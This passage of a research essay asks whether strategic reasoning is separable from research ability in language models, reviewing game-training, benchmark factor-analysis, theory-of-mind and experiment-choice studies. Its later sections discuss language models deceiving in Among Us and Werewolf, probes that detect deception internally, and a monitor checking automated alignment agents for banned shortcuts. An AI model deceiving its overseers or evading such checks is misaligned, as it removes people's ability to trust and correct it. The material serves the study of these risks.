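| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 82% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 69% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 221% |

On Qwen3-4B-Base, training on the larger set of games raised the average by 17.0 points, and training on the non-game problems raised it by 15.3, so 90% of the gain can be achieved without games. The original three games did slightly worse than the non-game problems. When Li and colleagues repeated the tests on three versions of this model, the averages changed by at most 0.4 points, so the 1.7-point gap between the larger set of games and the non-game problems is probably not just noise in the testing. Retraining the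 models might change the gap more.

On Mistral-Nemo, the non-game problems helped more than twice as much as the games. On the other three models, a developer who wanted a good reasoner without practice against opponents would have lost 1.7 to 3.3 points by leaving out the games.

The strongest evidence for training on games comes from mathematics. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the larger set of games raised the mathematics average from 32.5 to 45.7, while the non-game problems raised it only to 40.6, even though 43% of them were mathematics. Li and colleagues point out that many of the invented games use arithmetic to decide the winner, so the teacher's reasoning contains a lot of calculation. Training on the original games, which need little arithmetic, raised the average to 39.6. If the arithmetic explains the larger gain, solo puzzles with the same scoring rules should help as much.

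But it doesn't explain the results for Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 50.5 in mathematics after training on the original games alone and 44.4 after training on the non-game problems. Another possible reason is the length of the reasoning. The non-game set had 40,042 solutions and the game set only 8,208 records for what appears to be the same amount of text, so the game records must be several times longer. Practice at long reasoning could help with competition problems whether or not it involves an opponent. The experiment also can't rule out that games teach something formal problems do not.

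Li and colleagues also trained a version on the game records with the reasoning deleted, leaving only the moves. The average score for Qwen3-4B-Base fell to 28.8, well below its starting point, because the model had learned to answer immediately without reasoning first. The improvement therefore comes from the written reasoning rather than from good moves alone.

This version scored 37.0% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 33.6% for the untrained model and 38.0% for the version that also learned the reasoning. Evidently, a model can gain a few points on this test without getting better at scientific reasoning. None of the tests in these studies requires a model to choose an experiment, so even a large gain would be weak evidence about research planning.

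After distillation, Li and colleagues had the models play the games against themselves. This raised the averages by 0.3 to 2.8 points, but the researchers did not compare self-play with rewarding the models for solving non-game problems.

Liu and colleagues compared self-play on games with rewarding Qwen3-4B-Base for correct answers to mathematics problems. The model averaged 46.0 on their eight tests after mathematics training and 44.5 after self-play, though mathematics had an advantage because six of the tests were mathematical. Training on both gave an average of 46.5 with games first and 47.9 with mathematics first. Mathematics alone had added 12.0 points and games alone 10.5. If the two kinds of training taught different things, these gains would add up to 22.5, but the best combined gain was 13.9. Some of the shortfall may come from the remaining problems being harder, while the rest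 suggests that games and mathematics mostly improve the same abilities.

### A shared ability or one the model already had

Training on games and training on mathematics might have overlapping effects because strategic and formal reasoning share core skills, which either kind of training strengthens. Or any structured practice might help the model more reliably use reasoning it had already learned from text.

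Research on spurious rewards supports the idea that training draws out abilities a model already has. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Rulin Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that models such as Qwen2.5-Math became substantially more accurate at mathematics even when the rewards were random or incorrect. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three kinds of spurious reward. A random reward gives each answer 1 or 0 with equal probability. An inverted reward gives correct answers 0 and wrong answers 1. The third kind rewards the model for matching its own most common answer when that answer is wrong. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so any improvement under them has to come from something already in the model.

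Higher scores after training may not reflect better reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results to contamination, which happens when test questions leak into the text a model learned from. Training might then make the model better at recalling answers it has seen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* also describes a switch from reasoning to recall. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on leaked answers. Training programs usually clip each update to keep it small, and under random rewards the clipped updates mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. If a model more consistently uses a method that usually works, its score can rise without its learning anything new.

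Liu and colleagues considered whether their gains could have a similar cause. They trained a model against an opponent that moved at random, so that luck affected the rewards, and its performance collapsed. They concluded that spurious rewards alone could not explain the benefit of self-play. This is useful evidence but not quite the right test, because rewards against a random opponent still depend partly on the model's play, and the games are also different. A better control would keep the self-play games as they were and decide each winner by a coin toss. If the mathematics scores still rose, the gains would not depend on winning.

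Another of their experiments shows how much mathematics scores depend on the model writing out its reasoning. When they left out the step that subtracts each role's average score, the model gradually stopped reasoning and gave only moves. Its mathematics average fell from 35% to 12%. Playing tic-tac-toe, poker and a trading game is unlikely to have erased that much mathematical knowledge. The training probably reduced the model's tendency to use it.

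The idea that training draws out existing reasoning explains most of these results better than the idea that it strengthens a shared core. It explains why models that had already learned to reason step by step gained little, why training on non-game problems also worked, and why beating a fixed opponent did not help. The larger advantage of games over mathematics on Qwen3-8B-Base is harder to explain this way, unless longer reasoning caused it.

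This conclusion supports the separability view less than it may seem to. The reasoning that practice draws out could be a general ability that a model uses both for mathematics and for outwitting people. A defender of the general-faculty view can accept that games taught the models little, because on that view the models already had most of the ability that games exercise.

### Working with other models

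In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a benefit that may be specific to dealing with others. They trained Qwen3-4B, which could already reason step by step, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, so each has to work out what a partner means by a hint.

When the model worked alone, its average on seven tests rose only from 60.7 to 62.8. Most of this gain came from one mathematics test, on which its score rose from 39.8% to 52.0%. The other six scores rose by an average of 0.4 points. Yuan and colleagues then used the model in two systems in which several copies work together. The average rose from 72.5 to 76.0 in the system where the copies argue for opposing answers, and from 79.1 to 82.2 in the one where they cooperate.

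The results differ most for graduate-level science. After game training, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 39.4% to 34.9% when it worked alone, but rose from 37.9% to 45.5% in the debates. With 198 questions, these changes amount to nine fewer correct answers and 15 more, so chance may account for part of them. Yuan and colleagues also classified the errors in the debates and found that failures in how the models interacted, such as ignoring another's argument, fell by 11.5 percentage points.

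So the games may have taught the model to respond to another party without making it a better scientist. That would fit the separability view, though the model also improved at following its assigned role. Research systems often divide work among several models, so a developer of such a system would have a reason to include games in training even if they didn't help a model working alone. The same training might then make the system better at strategy.

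Yuan and colleagues also confirmed that training against a fixed opponent produces narrow skills. A model that practised Kuhn poker against a fixed expert stayed fairly good at Kuhn poker but scored zero on each of the five other games.

### Whether mathematics improves strategic play

For building a safe research assistant, the effect of mathematics and science training on strategic ability matters more than the effect of game training on mathematics. Developers can leave games out of the assistant's training, and the comparison with non-game problems suggests that they would lose little by doing so. But a research assistant has to be trained on mathematics and science, and if that training also makes a model better at predicting and outwitting opponents, leaving out games won't keep it from becoming good at strategy.

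The experiments on games nearly test whether training on other problems improves play. Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics alone but report no game results for it. Li and colleagues measured how well their game-trained models played 54 game variants they had not practised, but did not measure this for their model trained on non-game problems, which would have been ideal for the test.

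The instruction-trained version of the model that Liu and colleagues used provides some indirect evidence. Across six games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, it won 57.6% on average, compared with 18.7% for the base model and 59.5% for the version trained on all three games. In the negotiation game it won 46.2%, while a version trained only on that game won 39.1%. In Truth and Deception, where one player knows which statement is true and tries to mislead the other, it won 75.5%, compared with 49.6% for the base model.

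So a model can become about as good at these simple games without Liu and colleagues' training. This slightly favours the general-faculty view. But training to follow instructions covers many subjects, including conversation, and the results don't show how much mathematics contributed. Some of the improvement may again have come from making valid moves.

The queen in Kuhn poker would allow a more precise experiment. Researchers could teach two copies of a model the rules and the required format, then train one on mathematics and the other on choosing experiments. Each copy would then hold the queen against opponents that bluff with a jack at different rates, and the researchers would record whether it calls more often when the rate is above one in three. In one version, the model would be told the bluffing rate and would need only the arithmetic. In the other, it would have to infer the rate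 from earlier play against an opponent that adapted to it. If training on mathematics or experiments helped only when the rate was known, it would have improved the model's calculation but not its ability to predict its opponent. If it helped in both versions, research training would be teaching at least some strategy.

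## How models score on research and on strategic tasks

When researchers compare many trained models, the ones that do well at one kind of task usually do well at others. This fits the general-faculty view. But few of the tests in these comparisons involve choosing an experiment or facing an opponent, and scores on two kinds of task can rise together even when the tasks depend on separate abilities.

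### How factor analysis finds a general ability

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain why scores on different tests go together. Suppose researchers give many models tests of enzyme design, mathematics, poker and negotiation, and find these correlations:

| | Mathematics | Poker | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme design | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Mathematics | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
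| Poker | | | 0.70 |

A test's loading is its correlation with the hidden general ability. If two tests have only that ability in common, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for enzyme design, 0.8 for mathematics and 0.7 for poker fit the correlations among the first three tests exactly, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that test's scores that the general ability accounts for, which is 81% for enzyme design and 49% for poker.

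A loading of 0.6 for negotiation fits its correlations with enzyme design and mathematics. Given poker's loading of 0.7, the correlation between poker and negotiation should then be 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, but it is 0.70. Poker and negotiation must both measure something that the other tests don't, such as skill at reading opponents, so the analysis would need another factor. Without negotiation, a single factor would have fitted perfectly, because an ability that only one test measures can't show up as a factor of its own.

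### One large factor in language models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared how models rank on pairs of benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. The median rank correlation was 0.73. Correlations were almost as high between tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, as between tests from the same category.

Studies of the factors behind these correlations generally find one much larger than the rest. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the largest factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten tests, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found 79.4% for a set of recent frontier models. Scores on some pairs of tests are still only weakly correlated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*,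 the correlation between a coding test and a broad test of difficult knowledge was 0.04.

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what remained after removing general capability. It used principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis and finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation. The largest component accounted for about half the variation and gave every test a positive weight. The second largest was borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weaker at interpreting images and at advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, which is why the component is called "Claudiness".

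This leftover component seems to reflect what a company chose to work on. It provides little evidence about strategic reasoning, because none of the 12 tests with the most weight in the general component requires a model to outwit anyone.

Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis of 29 models found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These factors were far from independent, since comprehension and reasoning had a correlation of 0.51.

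### Why models might improve at everything together

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in either world.

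An invented example shows how the contingent explanation could work. Two companies each release three models. Company A always puts more effort into science, and company B into poker:

| Generation | A: science | A: poker | B: science | B: poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| 2 | 55 | 45 | 45 | 55 |
| 3 | 85 | 75 | 75 | 85 |

Across all six models, science and poker scores have a correlation of 0.92. But in every generation, the model that scores higher on science scores lower on poker. The correlation comes from both companies improving both skills over time, and it would be just as high even if progress in one skill never helped the other.

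Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data. Some tests cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Epoch AI takes Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, and companies' spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence. But companies might buy such data even if training on it also improved other skills.

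The ADeLe Team, which developed another way of scoring models, adds that factor analysis suits people better than AI systems because the structure of human abilities is stable, whereas the population of models changes every few months. An ability that every model in a sample has, or that every model lacks, causes no differences between them, so it produces no factor. If all the models in a study were equally poor at bluffing, the analysis would miss bluffing.

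These samples also include only general-purpose models that learned from human writing, not specialised systems such as AlphaTensor. The general factor therefore describes the models companies have chosen to build, and it is weaker evidence about whether they could build a model that can do research but is bad at strategy.

### Rating what each question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts by rating the questions instead of looking at correlations. Its method, ADeLe, uses 18 scales, each of which rates how much a question demands of a particular ability or kind of knowledge, from 0 to 5 or more. Mind modelling has a separate scale from logical reasoning and quantitative reasoning. For example, a question about a story in which Sally doesn't know that someone has moved her marble might rate 4 for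 mind modelling and 0 for quantitative reasoning, while a puzzle about which As are Bs might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for mind modelling.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and its ratings of a sample agreed well with those of five people. Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. This score doesn't depend on which other models are in the study, so it avoids one of the main problems with factor analysis.

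As expected, the reasoning models in the group, which write out many steps before answering, were better at logical and quantitative questions. They were also better at mind modelling, even when they were small. The general-faculty view predicts this, because developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which summarises the version that appeared in Nature in 2026, reports that GPT-5 was also better than earlier kinds of model at interpreting what users intend.

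The improvement in mind modelling could still come from better logic. To score a model at level 4 on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use questions rated 4 on that scale and no higher than 4 on any other. A level-4 question about minds can also require level-4 logic, so a model that improved only at logic would answer more of these questions correctly. Only about 300 questions on mind modelling were usable, and Zhou and colleagues advise caution about the result. Few of their tests have the model interact with anyone.

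### Reasoning models on theory-of-mind tests

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, looked for the same benefit and did not consistently find it. They compared five reasoning models with four others on three tests:

- HiToM has stories about people who move objects and sometimes lie. A hard question asks where one person thinks another thinks a third believes something is, with up to four levels of belief.
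- ToMATO asks about the mental states of characters in conversations.
- ToMBench covers a wide range of beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions.

The table gives the reasoning model's score minus the other model's, in percentage points:

| Models compared | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4o | +14.0 | −0.5 | +2.1 |
| o4-mini and GPT-4o | −6.0 | −3.0 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | −14.5 | −3.3 | +3.8 |
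| Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning | −7.7 | −5.7 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning | +9.4 | −1.8 | +2.1 |

The reasoning models did better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO in every comparison. The Qwen comparisons best isolate the effect of reasoning because each uses the same weights with reasoning switched on or off. Gong and colleagues conclude that progress in formal reasoning does not fully carry over to theory of mind, which needs abilities of its own. Their conclusion would support the separability view.

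But the result on HiToM depended heavily on the question format. When the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, so that a model had to name the location itself, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with reasoning but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% without it. Reasoning therefore lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about 8 points when the options were given and raised it by about 12 when they were not.

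Gong and colleagues explain that reasoning models tended to look for arguments in favour of the listed options instead of working through the story. Some of what looks like weak theory of mind may therefore be a poor approach to multiple-choice tests. Removing the options doesn't work for every test, because many questions about people's motives have more reasonable answers than a marker can list.

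A limit on the length of answers may also have lowered some scores. The researchers generally allowed 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster at that length, so it may have run out of room before finishing. Making Qwen3-8B stop reasoning after 1,500 tokens and answer at once raised its score to 70.6%, as this explanation would predict. Gong and colleagues instead think that long deliberation makes models lose track of whose perspective they are following. Their results for o3 could fit either explanation, since it scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning setting and 69.3% at its highest.

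The comparison is therefore weaker evidence for separate abilities than its averages suggest. It doesn't show that they are a single ability either, because even a model that did perfectly on these tests might not notice when it needs to think about minds. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) divide theory of mind into two steps: deciding whether, and how deeply, to consider what others believe, and then drawing the right conclusion. In most tests, the question makes the first step obvious. When they asked GPT-4o how many levels of belief each question required, it was nearly perfect. They argue that the second step is mostly a logic problem.

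James Randi's conjurors fooled physicists who didn't think to suspect their volunteers. A strategist has to notice, without being told, that someone could gain by misleading them, and theory-of-mind tests rarely measure this ability.

### Scoring the choice of experiments

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures research planning more directly. It contains ten simulated worlds based on scientific models, such as the spread of a disease or the growth of an animal population. A language model chooses an experiment, sees the result and chooses again, up to ten times. It then predicts the results of new experiments and explains its findings to another model that has not seen the data.

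The simulation lets the researchers estimate the expected information gain of any experiment. A model's regret is the largest expected gain among 100 randomly picked experiments minus the expected gain of the experiment the model chose, so lower regret is better. If the best of the 100 would yield 0.8 bits and the model's choice 0.5, its regret is 0.3. GPT-4o had the lowest regret of the six models. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen sometimes predicted well despite choosing less informative experiments, so even within research, a model can be good at using data but worse at collecting it.

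Two models that had extra training on mathematics and code made worse predictions after experimenting than the ordinary Qwen models did. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that such narrow training may have weakened their broader abilities. This is a reason not to use mathematics scores as a measure of research planning. If reasoning training improves mathematics but not theory of mind, that doesn't show that research planning and theory of mind are separate, because the same training may not improve research planning either.

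Several of the ten worlds involve people. In one, the model invents gambling games and asks simulated participants how a player would feel about the outcome. In another, it asks participants whom a self-driving car should save. Their answers follow fixed probabilities and don't depend on what the experimenter is trying to learn, so the model is still planning against nature. A researcher can study human behaviour this way without strategic reasoning, as long as the participants have no reason to mislead.

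Gandhi and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 in worlds that provide the kinds of experiment to choose from. These worlds leave out the cost of experiments, and a model never has to decide which scientific question to pursue.

A newer system, described in *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026), uses an ordinary algorithm to choose experiments. The system keeps a set of candidate equations and a probability for each. The algorithm picks the experiment that should best tell the equations apart, runs it and updates the probabilities. The system uses a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, only to suggest new equations when the leading one predicts badly.

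In one set of tasks, the system had to find the law that relates the speed of a reaction to seven quantities, including temperature and acidity. Murphy gives three examples. After 15 experiments, the new system and an earlier one had each met the accuracy threshold on two of the three, but they failed on different laws. Murphy reports that, over the full set of tasks, the new system learned more from each experiment than the systems he compared it with.

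The algorithm that chooses the experiments has no representation of people and couldn't bluff. It is a working example of the formal result that choosing an experiment doesn't require a model of an opponent. But the system's ideas come from a language model that was trained on a great deal of text about people, and a person decides which reaction to study.

### Open-ended research

Choosing among ready-made experiments is much easier than deciding how to approach an open question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and the papers' authors graded their work. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

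So an agent can be good at carrying out experiments and bad at planning a research project. If the same agent also lost at poker, that would not show that a good research planner can be bad at strategy, because the agent isn't yet a good research planner. But two papers are a very small sample, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them stricter.

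OpenAI describes a similar division of labour in its own work. In September 2026, it said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, this means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.

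OpenAI wrote that people "still set our research priorities" and judge which ideas and results to pursue. People therefore remain in charge of much of research planning, as defined so far. The statement doesn't show whether the agents would do this badly or whether OpenAI prefers not to let them. Measures of how much work agents do can't settle this, because they don't test whether an agent could rank research directions if asked.

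### Scoring play against an opponent

Researchers can score an experiment against the best one available, but the best strategic choice depends on the opponent. In the earlier choice between two tests, an auditor who always runs the strong test catches 82% of systems that usually prepare for the weak one, but only 10% of those that prepare for the strong one. An auditor who follows the equilibrium policy catches 37% of either group.

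To describe their skill, researchers would need at least two scores. One is how far a player's result can fall below the equilibrium result if the opponent plays perfectly, which game theorists call exploitability. The other is how much the player gives up against an opponent with a habit that it could learn:

| Auditor's policy | Loss to a perfect opponent | Loss against a predictable opponent |
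|---|---|---|
| Always run the strong test | 27 points | 0 points |
| Follow the equilibrium policy | 0 points | 45 points |

A poker program can achieve low exploitability by calculating a sound policy, without learning anything about its opponent. It has to learn a predictable opponent's habits to win as much as possible from them, and it has to anticipate a change in tactics to keep winning once the opponent notices. Only anticipating the change clearly requires strategic reasoning, since an auditor can learn a fixed habit by ordinary experiment.

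A single win rate mixes all of this together. Liu and colleagues trained small models on games and measured their skill against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, so their results depend on that model's weaknesses. Shadarevian and colleagues' computer-generated betting games come closer to separating these skills, because each game has one score for how much it depends on looking ahead and another for how much it depends on who the opponent is. If a model played worse mainly as the second score rose, that would suggest it is weak at reading opponents rather than at planning.

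GPT-4o chose the most informative experiments of the six models in the BoxingGym study and had the highest ToMATO score of the nine in the theory-of-mind comparison. This fits the general-faculty view, but one model can't establish a correlation, and ToMATO measures how well a model answers questions about a conversation, not how well it can outwit someone in one.

A better study would test models of about the same age, from different companies, on three kinds of task: choosing experiments, playing against adaptive opponents, and solving mathematics problems. If game scores correlated more strongly than a general factor predicted, as poker and negotiation do in the invented table, that would suggest a distinct strategic ability. A defender of the general-faculty view could still attribute the pattern to how much each company had trained its models on games. They would find it harder to explain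 a model that planned research very well but kept losing to adaptive opponents despite long practice and a strong incentive to win.

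## AI systems that do alignment research, and what modelling deception takes

An AI system that does alignment research will sometimes have to study systems that deceive. It might need to produce, predict or detect a deception, and it may be good at one of these tasks but bad at another. In Project Alpha, two conjurors produced deceptions by swapping the labels on spoons, and James Randi predicted such tricks in his list of precautions. A researcher who marked the spoons and later found one under the wrong label would have detected a trick, even if they could never have performed it.

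Some researchers think these tasks depend on theory of mind. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an agent can't intentionally give others false beliefs unless it understands that they can have them. This is stricter than Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition, under which a program that had learned to bluff by trial and error might count as a deceiver. *AVCORP* (2026) similarly argues that a deceiver reasons one step further about beliefs than its target does, so a detector has to consider what the other party wants it to believe, and why. For example, a supervisor reading an AI's report that an experiment failed would ask what the AI could gain from people believing it.

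If this is right, an assistant that can't model other minds would be bad at catching deceptive AI systems. But the marked spoons suggest that good measurements alone are enough to detect some deception.

### Producing and detecting deception in Among Us

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) compares how well language models deceive with how well they detect deception. Eighteen models played a text version of the video game Among Us, in which two impostors hide among five crewmates. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out both impostors. Impostors win by killing enough crewmates or lasting until time runs out. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the players talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to remove.

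The researchers explained the rules but gave no examples of how to deceive. The impostors came up with tactics anyway. One killed a player and then decided to call an emergency meeting to turn attention towards the others.

Each model received a deception rating for its games as an impostor and a detection rating for its games as a crewmate. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which an impostor's expected chance of winning is:

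E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − I)/400))

Here I is the impostor's rating and C is the crewmates' average rating. An impostor rated 1,600 has a 64% chance of winning against crewmates who average 1,500. A win raises its rating by 32 × (1 − 0.64) ≈ 12 points, and a loss lowers it by 32 × 0.64 ≈ 20 points.

After 2,054 games, reasoning models had much higher deception ratings than the other models. Smaller models and models without reasoning training did about as well at detection as the leading ones. The difference in deception ratings could mean that training on mathematics and code also makes a model better at deceiving people. That would favour the general-faculty view, and the experiments on game training did not measure this effect. But the ratings depend only on who won, and an impostor can win without deceiving anyone.

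### What an impostor's wins measure

In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) measured deception separately from winning across 8,718 games and 21 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Before and after the discussion in each meeting, every player stated how likely it thought each of the others was to be an impostor. A successful deceiver should make the crewmates less suspicious of it.

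When the models played against copies of themselves, crewmates' suspicion of the impostor rose on average, by 0.5 to 17 percentage points depending on the model. Impostors still won about a quarter of these games by killing efficiently and surviving.

When different models played each other, a model's rating as a crewmate correlated strongly with its skill at detecting impostors (0.81). Its rating as an impostor correlated less with its skill at deceiving (0.22) than with a measure of survival (0.47). Two other rating systems gave the same pattern. Larger models were better at detection but not at deception, the reverse of what Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had concluded from win rates. The reasoning models in the earlier study may have won because they planned their movements and killings better, in which case their wins would be weak evidence of how well they lie.

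These results don't show that the models can't deceive. Mirakhor compares beliefs before and after a discussion, so an impostor who limits a rise in suspicion still gets a negative score. The game program also alerted listeners when a claim contradicted what they had seen, which made lies easier to detect. An impostor may do most of its deceiving before a meeting starts, by faking tasks where others can see. *Lies We Can See* (2026) moves the game into the three-dimensional world of Minecraft because text versions can't test deception through movement.

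Other games give mixed results. In *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), one player has to kill the others while they search a house for a key. More advanced models were better killers in 18 of 24 comparisons, and their advantage seemed to come from persuasion during discussions. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us and found that impostors were usually evasive and seldom told outright lies. They became more evasive under pressure, but this rarely helped them win.

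*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes a study of the game Werewolf in which the werewolves made deceptive statements on 31% of their turns, while other players judged statements correctly only about 52% of the time. It concludes that the models find it much easier to produce deception than to detect it. But the 31% figure measures how often the models tried to deceive, not how often they succeeded, so the two figures can't be compared directly. The study also relied on the speakers' own reports of whether they had been honest.

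Together these studies show that skill at one task is a poor predictor of skill at the other, but their results differ on which skill improves faster as models become more capable. They also show that a model can win a game about deception mostly by planning well, so a high win rate is weak evidence of strategic reasoning.

### Detecting deception from inside a model

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tried to detect deception from a model's internal activity. They used a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. They trained the probe on examples from outside the game, in which Phi-4 was told to be either honest or dishonest, and then applied it to Phi-4's play.

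The probe's score is how often it would rank a deceptive example above an honest one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. Given only what a player said in a meeting, the probe scored 0.98. Most actions in the game involve no speech. Across all actions, the probe scored 0.65 when given only the action and 0.95 when also given the model's written reasoning.

This is good evidence that detecting deception doesn't always require strategic reasoning. The probe does not represent the impostor's goals or what it is trying to make others believe, so a research assistant with no opponent model could use such a probe. But the probe requires access to the deceiver's network, which someone negotiating with another company's AI would not have.

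The probe may also have detected the model's role as an impostor rather than deception, because impostors do nearly all the deceiving in the game. *Telling FIBS* (2026) separates role from deception by collecting true and false statements from both impostors and crewmates. Crewmates lied so rarely that all 1,616 of their false statements had to come from replays in which the model was instructed to lie.

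Finding signs of deception inside a model was also much easier than preventing it. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso identified two internal features, patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning, that helped distinguish deceptive from honest play. They then tried to make a Llama model lie less by strengthening or weakening such features. Small changes did not affect how the impostors played, and large ones made their output incoherent. Engineers who hope to remove strategic reasoning from a research assistant could face the same problem, because a feature that reveals an ability may not give them a way to control it.

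### Whether predicting a deception means finding it

Someone who could predict a chess champion's every move could play as well as the champion by making those moves. Similarly, an auditor who could predict exactly how a clever AI would deceive its supervisors would already have a working plan for deceiving them. Whether the auditor would ever use the plan is a matter of disposition, but an assistant that makes such predictions has the capability for strategic reasoning. Strategic reasoning therefore can't be separated from research that depends on such predictions, though it may be separable from other research, such as enzyme design.

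Much useful research only requires predicting that a system might deceive people, without predicting how. A bank, for example, can require two signatures on every large payment without working out how a dishonest clerk would steal. Recognizing that a trick would work is also often easier than inventing it, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. An assistant could therefore check a laboratory's safeguards against a list of known deceptions, such as Randi's.

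How much this helps depends on how inventive the deceiver is. A supervisor who wants to block every deception in advance has to think of all the ones that might work, while the deceiver needs only one. Detection can favour the supervisor, because a deceiver may have to keep its story consistent for months and a single slip can expose it. A research programme that relies on catching slips therefore needs a much less capable assistant than one that relies on predicting plans.

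Mirakhor's game program shows that a model can also produce a deception without devising it. After each killing, the program gave the model playing the impostor an alibi and three ready-made cover stories, so the model only had to choose a story and defend it. A filter also rejected self-defeating statements, such as confessions. With the filter on, 55% of impostors' statements contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 18% when it was off.

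### Reducing a failure that has a score

In some alignment research, people have already worked out what a failure such as deception looks like and how to measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten such problems, including deception, flattery, seeking power and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For deception, the agents had to stop a small model from saying things it knew to be false when under pressure.

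Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeated these steps:

1. Read earlier research and the other agents' results, and rank a few possible training methods.
2. Write a short paper describing the best one before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, another copy of Claude, which rejects banned shortcuts such as training on the test questions.
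4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes and send it to a separate program for scoring.
5. Share the result and choose the next method.

The score combines three to five tests. For each test, the program calculates how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the new method closes. The score is the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three tests scores (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 34%, although the ordinary average is 47%. A method that closes none of the gap on one of the tests scores zero overall.

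The agents improved scores on all ten problems. The leading methods also worked on a test the agents never saw and, with few exceptions, in conversations where another AI invented new situations to provoke the bad behaviour. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety worked for up to eight hours and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which scored well by luck.

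Some agents started from a human idea, and they did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This suggests that, given a score to improve, the agents could do much of the research planning themselves. But they were not very adventurous, and on flattery, 98% of their methods followed the same published approach.

The agents' methods may also have drawbacks that the study missed. Scores on following instructions fell for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The check on general ability had so few questions that it could reject a method only if the score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

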